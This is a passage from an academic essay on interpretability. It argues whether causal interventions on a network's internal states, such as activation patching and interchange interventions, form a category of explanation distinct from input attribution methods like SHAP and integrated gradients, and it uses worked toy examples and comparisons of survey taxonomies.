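Premise 3 also needs a restriction, because a claim about a state can't be refuted if researchers may choose any alignment map. Even with the map fixed in advance, refutability doesn't distinguish these methods, because many other explanations of a network make predictions that anyone can test by running the network again. LIME's linear model, for instance, predicts the output for neighbouring inputs that LIME never sampled.

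In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) tested whether LIME and SHAP scores identify features that are necessary or sufficient for a prediction, using models for three datasets of income and credit records. If a feature is necessary, changing it should reverse the prediction. If it is sufficient, keeping it fixed should preserve the prediction however the other features change. The top-ranked features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. In two of the datasets, changing features outside the top three reversed more predictions than changing any of the top three, although the larger number of features outside the top three may explain part of this. With a model that predicted hospital admissions from over 200 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature reversed more predictions than changing its first-ranked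 one.

Interventions on inputs can therefore refute a causal reading of attribution scores, but they can't refute a claim about which internal state carried the effect if the network's outputs would be the same whether or not the claim is true. Premise 3 is true in its restricted form, but it separates the two groups of methods only if premise 4 is also true.

### Two networks that compute the same sum

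A small example comes close to proving premise 4. Two networks add three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. The first computes *x* + *y* as an intermediate state and then adds *z*. The second computes *y* + *z* and then adds *x*. The table compares them on the base input (1, 2, 3).

| | (*x* + *y*) + *z* | *x* + (*y* + *z*) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Attribution scores for *x*, *y* and *z*, with a baseline of zeros | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
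| Output with the intermediate state from (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 13 |
| Output with the intermediate state from (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 |

Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give the scores in the second row. All three methods depend only on how outputs vary with inputs, so using all 1,000 possible inputs wouldn't help.

The swap from (4, 5, 7) gives different outputs in the two networks. The first network takes *x* and *y* from the source and computes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, while the second takes *y* and *z* and computes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13. Anyone who claimed that the second network's intermediate state holds *x* + *y* would have wrongly predicted 12.

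The choice of pairs matters, because the swap from (4, 5, 6) gives 12 in both networks. If *x′*, *y′* and *z′* are the source's digits, the first network outputs *x′* + *y′* + *z* and the second outputs *x* + *y′* + *z′*. These are equal whenever *x′* − *x* = *z′* − *z*, which is true of 6.7% of all pairs. A random pair will probably reveal the difference, but a researcher whose sources always raised every digit by the same amount would never see it.

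The swaps reveal a difference between the networks that nobody can discover without access to the internals, even though ordinary runs can give the same outputs as the swaps. In both networks, the input (4, 5, 3) gives 12 and the input (1, 5, 7) gives 13. The networks differ in which of these two runs the swap reproduces.

Integrated gradients excludes this kind of information by design. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) require that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs receive identical attributions, an axiom they call implementation invariance. They reason that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input features, and that this definition doesn't refer to how a network computes the output. Gradients satisfy the axiom because of the chain rule. In the adders, the derivative of the output with respect to *x* is 1 whether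 *x* reaches the output directly or through an intermediate sum. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that without the axiom, scores could carry information about a network's architecture, and counts SHAP among the methods that satisfy it. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, LIME satisfies it too. They also acknowledge that their work doesn't address the logic a network uses.

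If two networks agree on every possible input, their internal differences can fairly be called unimportant, unless someone plans to edit or retrain them. But nobody can test a language model on every input. Mueller and colleagues imagine a model that refuses a user's request. An internal concept of toxicity may mediate the refusal, or the model may be reacting to something that often accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Both explanations could fit every prompt that researchers have tried and still predict different behaviour on new ones.

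### Attribution methods that depend on the implementation

Some input attribution methods break the axiom, which is a problem for the argument from the two adders. Sundararajan and colleagues give the following example of two networks with the same output for every input:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

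For the input (3, 1), both networks output 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, a ReLU multiplies the credit it passes back by the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. In *f*, the input to the final ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but its output rises by only 1. This halves the scores from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In *g*, the final ReLU's input and output both rise by 1, so it passes the credit back in full. The inner ReLU turns a rise of 3 in *x*₁ into a rise of 2, so the scores are 2 and −1.

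Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as implementation invariant, but this calculation contradicts them. Their classification is also hard to reconcile with their remark elsewhere in the survey that a method using discrete gradients on a ReLU network may lack implementation invariance.

DeepLIFT scores can therefore depend on a network's internals. But a score of 2 instead of 1.5 doesn't identify the state responsible for the difference or predict what would happen if someone changed that state. A reader couldn't recover the structure of *g* from its scores alone. Premise 4 still holds, because a score can depend on internal states without being a claim about them.

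### Chains of two and three variables

Geiger and colleagues express the distinction in terms of causal abstraction. The behaviour of a network is a causal model with just two variables, in which the input causes the output:

$$\text{input}\rightarrow\text{output}$$

They discuss LIME and integrated gradients under this heading. The simple model that LIME fits may have internal structure, such as the branches of a decision tree, but LIME compares only its outputs with the network's. Both adders have the same two-variable model.

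Causal mediation needs a third variable:

$$\text{input}\rightarrow\text{mediator}\rightarrow\text{output}$$

Changing the base (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3) raises the output of either adder by 6. In the first adder, swapping only the intermediate state gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the state mediates the whole rise and the three-variable chain is correct for this pair. In the second adder, the same swap gives 1 + 8 = 9, a rise of 3. The other 3 comes directly from *x*, so the chain is wrong for the second adder.

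A third variable isn't enough by itself, though. The high-level model for an ablation also has three variables, but the third only records whether the researcher has removed the component, and nothing from the input passes through it.

### Causal claims about inputs

A critic of premise 4 can point out that people do make causal claims with input attribution. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP scores should be causal. They distinguish a real feature of an object, such as a person's income, from the number that someone enters into the model. Whatever causes what in the world, the numbers entered cause the model's output. If *T* is the set of features whose values we fix, the effect of fixing them is

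$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_T=x_T)]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})\bigr]$$

where the other features, *X* with the subscript *T̄*, keep their usual joint distribution. Shapley values that use this expression average the effects of interventions.

Janzing and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs its first input and ignores the second, with data in which the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), the output exceeds its average by one half. If SHAP conditions on the features that are present, each input is credited with one quarter, although the second has no effect on the output. If SHAP intervenes on those features instead, the first input is credited with the full half and the second with zero. The original SHAP paper proposed conditioning as the ideal and the interventional calculation as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues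 conclude that the interventional calculation is the right method.

Mothilal and colleagues go further and interpret LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations as all concerning the causes of a particular prediction. They imagine a model that outputs 1 if 0.4*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃ is at least 0.5, with all three inputs equal to 1. Changing *x*₁ to 0 reverses the prediction, so *x*₁ is necessary, though no single input is sufficient. Changing only *x*₂ to 0 leaves the total at 0.5 and the prediction at 1, but *x*₂ can still count as a cause in a broader sense because it would make the difference if *x*₃ were 0.

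These arguments refute the claim that input attribution is never causal. Premise 4 is the narrower view that input attribution makes no causal claims about *mediating states*. Mothilal and colleagues mention that a network's layers are intermediate nodes in the causal model, and their definitions would apply to those nodes without much change. But their experiments only change inputs, which could not distinguish the two adders.

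A result from Geiger and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They show that integrated gradients can compute an interchange intervention when applied to a hidden layer with the source input's activations as the baseline. In the first adder, the intermediate state is 3 on the base input and 9 on the source input (4, 5, 7). The derivative of the output with respect to this state is always 1, so the state's score is (3 − 9) × 1 = −6. Subtracting the score from the ordinary output gives 6 − (−6) = 12, which is also the output after the swap. If the state had several neurons, we would subtract the sum of their scores. Geiger and colleagues note that this would be an inefficient way to run the experiment.

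The same formula can therefore support a claim about inputs in one use and a claim about a mediator in another. This doesn't make premise 4 false, because a score for a hidden layer is component attribution. But it does mean that the proposed category can't be defined by the formula a researcher uses. The same difficulty arises in practice with Neuron Shapley and conductance, which also apply attribution formulas to hidden units.

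### Ten borderline methods

The argument suggests four criteria for membership:

- **Internal site.** The explanation concerns a state that the network computes.
- **Causal method.** The researcher changes something and observes the effect.
- **Refutable claim.** Further interventions could show that the explanation is wrong.
- **Stated meaning.** The explanation includes what the state represents.

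The table applies them to ten methods that someone might want to include or exclude, with two undisputed members at the end for comparison.

| Method | Internal site | Causal method | What could refute the claim | Stated meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | no | yes | changing inputs | no |
| SHAP, read causally | no | yes | changing inputs | no |
| Counterfactual explanations | no | yes | changing inputs | no |
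| Grad-CAM | partly | estimated from gradients | changing inputs | no |
| TCAV | yes | estimated from gradients | changing states | yes |
| Linear probes | yes | no | new labelled examples | yes |
| Amnesic probing | yes | yes | changing states | partly |
| Sparse autoencoder features | yes | no | new examples | yes |
| Ablation | yes | yes | changing states | no |
| Activation steering | yes | yes | changing states | only of the added vector |
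| *Activation patching* | yes | yes | changing states | no |
| *Interchange intervention with a high-level model* | yes | yes | changing states | yes |

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would reverse the prediction, such as a higher income on a rejected loan application. Like occlusion and SHAP, it fails the first criterion. Text models blur the boundary between input and internal interventions a little. For these models, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which every word embedding is zero, which they acknowledge is not a valid input. The embeddings are the first thing the network computes, so changing them is strictly speaking an internal intervention. But an embedding is the network's fixed code for a word, and the resulting scores still describe words.

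Grad-CAM produces a heat map over an image from the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, where each channel is a grid of activations covering the image. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score over that channel, adds up the weighted channels, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Ablation-CAM, a variant that Sarpong and Commey describe, gets the weights by deleting one channel at a time. If deleting a channel lowers the class score from 8 to 6, the channel's weight is (8 − 6)/8 = 0.25.

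These two methods differ on the causal criterion but produce the same kind of map. People usually read the map as showing which part of the image mattered, which is a claim about the input. A researcher who reported the channel weights from Ablation-CAM would instead be making a claim about internal components. So where a method does its calculations doesn't determine whether its result is about the input or the model's internals.

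TCAV is the older method closest to causal interventions on activations. It learns the direction for a concept, such as "striped", from examples, and uses gradients to estimate whether a small shift of the activations in that direction would raise the score for a class, such as "zebra". It never carries out the shift, but excluding it for this reason would also exclude attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of most patches without carrying them out. Sarpong and Commey also place concept methods such as TCAV outside feature attribution, as a complementary research programme. TCAV doesn't test whether its label is right, since the word "striped" comes from the examples. An interchange intervention does test the label, by using the supposed meaning of a state to predict a particular output.

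### Reading, erasing and steering

A linear probe can detect information that the network never uses. Suppose the second adder has a spare neuron that holds *x* + *y* but has no connection to any later layer. A probe would recover *x* + *y* perfectly, and it would be true that the network contains this information. But copying the neuron's value from the run on (4, 5, 7) into the run on (1, 2, 3) would leave the output at 6. If the network added the neuron's value to the third input, as the high-level model does with *x* + *y*, the output would be 12.

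Another weakness of probes, Mueller and colleagues point out, is that they may pick up some other property that accompanies the intended one in the data. Even so, a linear probe can contribute to a causal experiment. Geiger and colleagues describe how its weights define a set of directions in the activations. Researchers can treat these directions as a hypothesis about where the network represents the property, then test it by swapping the values along them between inputs.

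Amnesic probing adds an intervention to the probe. The researcher removes the information that a linear probe would need to detect a property, then lets the run continue and measures how the behaviour changes. Geiger and colleagues discuss this family of methods as concept erasure. If a layer's representation of dogs matters for captioning, erasing it should make captions for pictures of dogs worse and leave other captions unchanged. The claim fails if the dog captions don't get worse or if other captions change. But the researcher specifies only the concept and not its possible values, so can't use the test to predict what the network would write if "cat" replaced "dog".

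Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as correlational. They are attractive because they can reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for. But once a researcher deletes a feature or swaps its value between inputs, the experiment is causal and the feature is the component under test. Sparse autoencoder features are therefore better thought of as a choice of component than as a type of explanation. The swap is slightly imprecise, though, because autoencoders never reconstruct activations perfectly.

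Ablation and steering pass the first three criteria, but they may provide no information about mediation, as the component that always outputs 5 shows. Steering vectors are often named, for example after the behaviour they are supposed to produce, but these names describe the effect of adding the vector rather than what the state holds in ordinary runs. Geiger and colleagues observe that one can also regard adapter tuning, which fine-tunes a model by training small added modules, as an intervention on activations at every position and layer. If an internal site and a causal method were enough, this training technique would count as a type of explanation.

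### Where to draw the line

Requiring a method to work on an internal site is too weak a criterion, because it admits every probe and every sparse autoencoder, and requiring it to be causal is also too weak, because that admits occlusion. Mueller and colleagues call the first broad class mechanistic, meaning research that tries to understand a model through the roles of its components or representations, and the second causal, meaning research that intervenes on inputs or representations. Requiring both excludes probes and occlusion, but still admits studies that steer a state without showing that the state carries anything from the input.

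Stated meaning, as a criterion, fails in the opposite direction. It excludes plain activation patching and most path patching, which are central cases, and admits probes that involve no intervention.

Requiring a method to make a refutable claim is the most defensible way to define the category, provided that we specify the claim and the test. The claim must be that an internal state carries some of the input's effect on the output, and it must be refutable by swapping the state's value between inputs. Activation patching, path patching and interchange interventions qualify. TCAV and amnesic probing also qualify when researchers use them to argue that a concept influences the output through a particular layer, although neither performs the swap. Occlusion, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and Grad-CAM heat maps do not qualify.

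Some methods can fall inside or outside the category. An ablation that replaces a state with its value on another input is an activation patch, so it belongs inside. Setting the state to zero supports a claim about what the network can do without, which differs from a claim about mediation. The claim that a probe can read *x* + *y* from a layer falls outside, while the claim that the network uses this sum to produce its answer falls inside, though the probe alone is poor evidence for it.

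The line therefore separates claims more cleanly than it separates methods, because a single method may support claims on both sides. The original argument's conclusion should be revised to say that causal claims about mediating states are a distinct kind of explanation, and that activation patching and related methods test them directly. This distinction is less convenient for a textbook that devotes one chapter to each method.

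Rewording a method's results doesn't move the method into the category, because the evidence stays the same. For example, someone could present the scores 1, 2 and 3 as showing that a network adds *x* and *y* first, but the scores would be the same if it added *y* and *z* first.

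## Whether existing categories already cover these methods

Causal claims about mediating states may be a distinct kind of explanation without needing a new category in textbooks. A critic can argue that "post-hoc, model-specific" already covers activation patching, that patching is just attribution applied to components instead of inputs, or that researchers were intervening on neurons years before anyone called for a separate category.

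### What "post-hoc, model-specific" puts together

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) surveys mechanistic interpretability, which it defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. It places the whole field under the classical heading of post-hoc, model-specific methods. This classification is correct and useful to someone choosing a method.

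The same heading covers methods that change nothing. One is the logit lens, which takes the hidden state *h* after an intermediate layer *ℓ* and multiplies it by the matrix that the network normally applies only after its last layer:

$$z_\ell = W_{\text{out}}\,h_\ell$$

The logit lens applies the model's unembedding to an intermediate layer's activations, which gives a logit for every token, as though the network had stopped at that layer. If the answer "Rome" first gets the highest logit after layer 14, it is readable there. But later layers may not use the information that makes it readable, and testing whether they do requires an intervention. Classical taxonomies give the same label to both the readout and the intervention.

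Kowalska and Kwaśnicka include the missing distinction between observing and intervening in their own taxonomy, which also sorts methods by task and by scope, from one neuron to a whole circuit. They define an intervention-based method as one that alters the network or its inputs. This definition alone would include occlusion, which is excluded only because the whole field is limited to inner computations.

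The classical label is enough to place activation patching in Molnar's taxonomy, but not to tell what sort of evidence a study offers. Someone who wants a separate category could reasonably settle for a subdivision called "interventions on internal states", since the level of the heading doesn't affect what a patching result supports.

### One kind of score for features, data and components

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, group the methods differently. They point out that the split between model-agnostic and model-specific methods can't sort component methods, because every one of them is model-specific. They sort by what receives the credit for an output *f*(*x*). An attribution function gives a score to each input feature, each training example or each internal component:

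$$\phi_i(x)\ \text{for feature } i,\qquad \psi_j(x)\ \text{for training example } j,\qquad \gamma_k(x)\ \text{for component } k$$

They then show that researchers calculate all three kinds of score with much the same techniques. The table gives some of their examples.

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one item and measure the effect | occlusion | retraining without one example | causal tracing, path patching |
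| Average over subsets (Shapley values) | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | saliency maps | comparing the gradients of training and test examples | attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | datamodels | COAR |

Datamodels predict a model's output based on which examples were in its training set. COAR predicts how removing a set of components changes the output. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of attribution differ mainly in perspective, not technique.

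For occlusion and ablation, the match is exact. One subtracts the output with a feature replaced, the other the output with a component replaced:

$$\phi_i=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }x_i\leftarrow x'_i),\qquad \gamma_k=f(x)-f(x;\,do(c_k=c'_k))$$

Other parallels are looser. Zhang and colleagues compare path patching with integrated gradients because both follow paths, but path patching follows a route through the network, while integrated gradients follows a line of inputs from a baseline to the real input. They acknowledge that the definitions of a path can differ. They also report earlier work showing that eight feature attribution methods, including occlusion, LIME and integrated gradients, approximate the model with a linear one near an input. They only hypothesize that component methods might fit the same framework.

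Grouping methods by technique is useful to people who develop them. In Zhang and colleagues' table, second derivatives appear among the methods for features and training data but not for components, so someone could try them on components. But the grouping doesn't show that the results support the same conclusions. Retraining without a training example shares a row with causal tracing, yet its result concerns what the model would have learned from different data.

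Zhang and colleagues call the three kinds of attribution complementary. They imagine a prediction for which input attribution gives no sign that the model relies on sensitive features, but component attribution finds neurons that encode biased patterns. So they too think it matters which object is scored. "Component attribution" is a reasonable name for methods that score internal states, and the remaining question is whether patching does more than produce a score.

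### Attribution formulas inside the network

Neuron Shapley applies the Shapley formula to neurons, scoring each by its contribution to the network's performance. Calculating exact scores for just the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would mean evaluating about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so the method samples them. A multi-armed bandit algorithm concentrates the sampling on neurons that might have the highest scores.

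Conductance extends integrated gradients to a hidden unit *h*. It measures how much of feature *i*'s score passes through that unit:

$$\text{conductance}_i(h)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The derivatives are taken at each point on the straight line from the baseline *x′* to the input *x*. Ordinary integrated gradients gives the same attributions for the two adders, which compute (*x* + *y*) + *z* and *x* + (*y* + *z*). On the input (1, 2, 3), with a baseline of zeros, conductance through the intermediate state is 1, 2 and 0 in the first network and 0, 2 and 3 in the second. Conductance therefore shows which inputs reach the output through that state, although it is an attribution method by any definition.

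This is a good argument for the critic. If an attribution formula can separate the two adders, advocates of a new category can't define it as everything attribution leaves out. They can only say that conductance, used this way, supports a claim about a mediating state.

But a conductance score isn't generally the effect of a swap. Suppose a network computes *S* = *x* + *y* and outputs *S* × *z*. The output is 9 on the base input (1, 2, 3) and 63 on the source input (4, 5, 7). Swapping only *S* gives 9 × 3 = 27, a rise of 18. Swapping only *z* gives 3 × 7 = 21, a rise of 12. The conductance scores for the source input, with the base input as the baseline, are 30 for *S* and 24 for *z*.

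The credits add up to the full rise of 54, while the two swap effects add up to only 30. Conductance moves all the inputs together, so the credit for *S* includes its effect while *z* is also rising. The score of 30 for *S* is the average of the effects of swapping *S* while *z* is 3 (18) and while *z* is 7 (42). Shapley values with *S* and *z* as the players give the same credits, 30 for *S* and 24 for *z*.

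No single patched run raises the output by 30. Scores that add up may be preferable for dividing the change among its causes, but predicting an experiment requires the 18. Both are numbers attached to a component, so component attribution, as a general category, has to include divisions of credit as well as measured effects.

### Estimating a patch from its gradient

Attribution patching aims at the measured effect, without running the patch. It assumes that the output measure *M* responds to an activation *h* in a straight line:

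$$\text{estimated effect}=(h_{\text{clean}}-h_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\nabla_h M\big|_{\text{corrupted run}}$$

The difference between the two activations measures how far the patch would move the state, and the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to that move. According to Zhang and colleagues, two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every component, whereas exact patching needs a separate run for each. A variant called edge attribution patching scores every connection the same way and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit.

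In the multiplication example, the estimate for *S* is 6 × 3 = 18, which is exact because the output is linear in *S* when *z* stays fixed. Large errors arise where the response is nonlinear. Suppose *M* = ReLU(*h* − 2), with *h* = 1 in the corrupted run and *h* = 5 in the clean run. Patching *h* raises *M* from 0 to 3, but the gradient at *h* = 1 is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of zero.

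Attention can produce the same error. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to its query hardly alters the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero. A large change to the query could still redirect the head to another token.

An estimate can also get the sign of an effect wrong when a component affects the output through routes that nearly cancel. If a component raises the output by 10 through one route and lowers it by 9.5 through another, its total effect is 0.5. An estimate that is 10% too low for the first route and right for the second gives 9 − 9.5 = −0.5.

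The most successful circuit-finding method on the MIB benchmark reduces the error from a bend by measuring the gradient at several points between the two activations. In the ReLU example, the gradients at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.75, and multiplying it by the distance of 4 gives the correct effect of 3.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes attribution patching as a fast way to find promising components, which researchers then check with exact patching. Attribution patching multiplies a gradient by the difference from a baseline, which is also a standard method in input attribution. But the resulting number estimates the effect of an intervention on an internal state, and running that intervention can show that the estimate is wrong.

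### Predictions that a score leaves out

Advocates of a new category can reply that an interchange intervention tests a specific output predicted from a stated model of the task, whereas a score only ranks components. Zhang and colleagues list interchange interventions as one way to perturb activations, alongside replacing them with zeros, averages, noise or learned values. This correctly describes how the activations are changed but omits the prediction being tested.

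Scoring an intermediate state by how much swapping it changes the output does not distinguish the two adders. The absolute change, averaged over all million pairs of base and source inputs, is 4.63 in both networks, because *x* + *y* and *y* + *z* have the same distribution when all digits are equally likely. Testing the hypothesis that the state holds *x* + *y* does distinguish them. The predicted output is right for every pair in the first network and for only 6.7% of pairs in the second.

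A critic can rightly answer that averaging, not scoring, loses the information. If the researcher kept a separate effect for each pair, anyone could check the hypothesis against the list, so the two approaches can share all their data. But the list doesn't contain the hypothesis itself, which predicts the result of each swap.

Scores can support predictions. COAR predicts the effect of removing several components by adding up their scores. If two components have scores of 2 and 3, removing both should lower the output by 5. A larger drop would refute the prediction, and could happen if each component can compensate for the loss of the other. However, the prediction comes from assuming that effects add, not from an account of what the components represent.

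The reply therefore holds for interchange interventions with a high-level model but is weak for ordinary activation patching. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing gives each layer and token an average recovered probability, which is a component attribution score. Although Mueller and colleagues favour a causal view of the field, they describe the earlier method of Vig and colleagues as assigning causal importance scores to neurons and attention heads. Recording that the scores belong to components is enough to separate these studies from occlusion.

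Even so, the component column is broader than the category of claims about mediating states, because it also includes the effects of zeroing components that carry no information from the input, such as the one that always outputs 5.

### Interventions on neurons before 2020

Another objection is that these methods are not new. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that when mechanistic interpretability moved from blogs into academic research, many researchers in natural language processing criticised it for "rediscovering" methods they already used. Advocates replied that their focus on detailed mechanisms gave a deeper understanding. Probing clearly supports the critics' point, because it predates mechanistic interpretability and many people now count it as mechanistic. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe documented the divide between the two communities.

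Other parts of the field have older roots. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders back to 1990s work on sparse coding. It also compares the search for circuits with research from the same decade that extracted from recurrent networks finite-state automata, which are simple machines with a fixed set of states and transitions.

For interventions on activations, Mueller and colleagues give a more specific history. They count the 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams that popularised backpropagation as arguably the first mechanistic study, because it examined every weight and activation in a small network. But that was observation. The interventions they mention come mostly from 2017 to 2019:

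- Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017) forced particular neurons in word representations on or off to study what they did.
- Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) trained a probe on a network's activations and then used the probe's gradients to change them.
- Bau and colleagues (2019) changed recognisable concepts in generated images by intervening on particular neurons, and other researchers soon used the idea to steer machine translation.

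In 2020, Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, which statisticians had developed decades earlier, to systematically compute an indirect effect for each component. Mueller and colleagues say that this work made such techniques popular.

Intervening on a hidden state was therefore not new in 2020. But forcing a neuron on or off is a kind of ablation or steering, and neither is enough to show that the neuron carries an effect of the input. The gradient edits and the changes to generated images also altered states without taking values from a run on another input. Swapping in values from another input therefore looks like the newer part, although a short survey can't establish that nobody had tried it.

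A method's age doesn't determine how to classify it. If anything, the earlier work makes the gap in the classical taxonomies harder to excuse, because several groups had already intervened on neurons by the time the taxonomies that Speith compared appeared, between 2019 and 2021. The objection that these methods are rediscoveries would be strong if an older taxonomy had already given such experiments their own class, but none of the taxonomies examined here had done so.

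### How newer surveys and textbooks sort the methods

Textbooks have begun to cover patching, but not consistently. Molnar's 2025 edition has no chapter on it. Van Duijn and colleagues give it a section in their chapter on mechanistic interpretability, which is among the advanced topics. Their book is about language models that act and use tools, so it isn't evidence of what a general XAI textbook would now include.

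One taxonomy divides interpretability into four paradigms. Behavioural methods relate inputs to outputs, attributional methods measure the influence of input features, concept-based methods look for human concepts in hidden layers, and mechanistic methods try to reverse-engineer the internal algorithm. This taxonomy classes linear probes as concept-based and activation patching as mechanistic. It also classes the logit lens and sparse autoencoders as mechanistic, although neither involves an intervention by itself.

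Van Duijn and colleagues contrast patching with observational tools in the text, and say that it allows definitive causal claims. That is too strong for most conclusions people draw from a patch. A change in the output does establish the effect of that replacement, but patched states may be unnatural, and a passed test may be consistent with several hypotheses. The chapter also uses "activation patching", "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as names for one technique, so a student who learned the field from it might not realise that only some of these experiments test what a state means.

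Barez and colleagues come closer to a category of causal interventions. In their survey, an analysis is mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals and makes causal claims through interventions such as ablation, patching and steering. Probes don't qualify unless someone uses the directions they find to intervene. They write that attribution methods begin to overlap with mechanistic ones when researchers apply attribution to internal representations.

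These criteria are similar to requiring an internal site and a causal method, so they admit steering a component that carries nothing from the input. The survey by Barez and colleagues has the definition that best fits interventions on activations, but surprisingly it covers only briefly causal abstraction, the method that makes the most specific predictions about them. It sets causal abstraction aside as "arguably mechanistic" because the method needs a different theoretical framework, and discusses it under concept-based approaches because its high-level variables can stand for human concepts.

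Mueller and colleagues sort studies by the type of mediator and by how researchers search for it. The types are full layers and submodules, neurons and attention heads, and directions or subspaces that don't line up with individual neurons. They classify by mediator because earlier surveys separated methods, such as finding circuits and aligning variables, that often work on the same components and therefore share the weaknesses of those components. Neurons are easy to list one by one, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which is a problem for both probing and patching.

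### The same four studies under five schemes

The table compares the schemes by applying them to the same four studies: Meng and colleagues' causal tracing of facts, Wang and colleagues' path patching of indirect object identification, Geiger and colleagues' interchange interventions on BERT, and Hewitt and Manning's (2019) probe, which recovers sentence structure from a network's activations without changing them. Where a survey doesn't classify a study, the table's classification is based on the survey's definitions.

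| Scheme | Causal tracing | Path patching | Interchange interventions | Syntax probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | intervention, circuit discovery | intervention, circuit discovery | intervention, hypothesis verification | observation, feature localisation |
| Zhang and colleagues | component attribution by perturbation | component attribution by perturbation | component attribution by perturbation | no place |
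| Mueller and colleagues | full layers and submodules | neurons and attention heads | full layers and submodules | full layers and submodules |
| van Duijn and colleagues | mechanistic | mechanistic | mechanistic | concept-based |
| Barez and colleagues | mechanistic | mechanistic | set aside as causal abstraction | concept-based |

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka draw the most distinctions among these methods. They distinguish the probe from the three interventions, and their list of milestones describes the causal abstraction study as hypothesis verification. But they treat patching as a tool for discovering circuits, although Meng and colleagues' main result concerned the effect of restoring one state at a time and identified no circuit. The task alone also doesn't distinguish Wang and colleagues' tests of connections between components from Meng and colleagues' tests of sites.

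The scheme by Zhang and colleagues puts all three interventions in one cell. This grouping makes it easy to see that causal tracing resembles occlusion, but it doesn't show that Geiger and colleagues had to predict a label before each swap. Probes don't fit anywhere in the scheme because a probe measures what a classifier can read from a layer, not how much the layer contributes to the output.

Sorting by mediator puts causal tracing and the probe in the same category, since both concern whole hidden vectors. Vig and colleagues' study falls in a different category because it examined neurons and heads, even though it used the same mediation framework as causal tracing. Sorting by search method separates the probe from causal tracing, because the probe requires training a classifier while causal tracing tries every site in turn. However, the search method isn't a reliable sign of intervention.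 Distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders both find their subspaces by optimisation, but only distributed alignment search intervenes on the network while doing so.

Van Duijn and colleagues make only one distinction, which separates the probe from the other three methods. That distinction would group the logit lens with the interventions, even though the logit lens only observes activations, so it can't be a distinction between observing and intervening. Barez and colleagues do separate observing from intervening, but they leave out causal abstraction, so they don't place tests of what a state means alongside tests of whether it affects the model's output.

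Some of these surveys draw distinctions that they don't use to classify studies. Mueller and colleagues say a study can aim to explain a behaviour, verify a hypothesis about a mechanism, or find a place to edit. To verify a hypothesis, they propose measuring whether the model changes as the hypothesis predicts, usually by interchange intervention accuracy. They use these three goals to decide what makes a good mediator, but the goals could also be used to classify studies. Combined with the split between observation and intervention, the goals would distinguish Geiger and colleagues' experiments from causal tracing and from the probe without a new top-level category.

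The source of the replacement value would still be missing, although it determines whether an experiment tests mediation or only what the network can do without one of its parts. Zhang et al. and Mueller et al. both discuss this choice in appendices, but neither group sorts studies by it.

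## Whether a causal finding about an internal state is an explanation

Classifying patching as a method of explanation assumes that its results explain something. They may instead be evidence from which someone could build an explanation. Two accounts from the philosophy of science, by James Woodward and Carl Craver, differ on whether such results are themselves explanations.

### What would have been different

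In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward argues that we explain an outcome by saying how it would have differed if its causes had been different. Intervention is the test for a cause. As Craver, Glennan and Povich summarise it in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), one variable is causally relevant to another if intervening on the first can change the second, provided the intervention affects the second only through the first.

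Meng and colleagues found that restoring one clean hidden state in GPT-2 XL partly brings back the correct answer to a corrupted factual prompt. The patch meets Woodward's condition because overwriting one activation can affect the output only through that activation. The finding also shows how the output would have differed if the activation had been different, so on Woodward's account it already explains something.

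Causal tracing on GPT-2 XL gives the effect of only one replacement value per prompt. It doesn't show what the model would answer if the state came from a prompt about another landmark. Woodward counts an explanation as deeper if it answers more questions of this kind. The adder's equation, output = *S* + *z*, gives the output for all 19 possible values of *S*, so it explains a network that matches it under interchange interventions much better than causal tracing explains GPT-2 XL.

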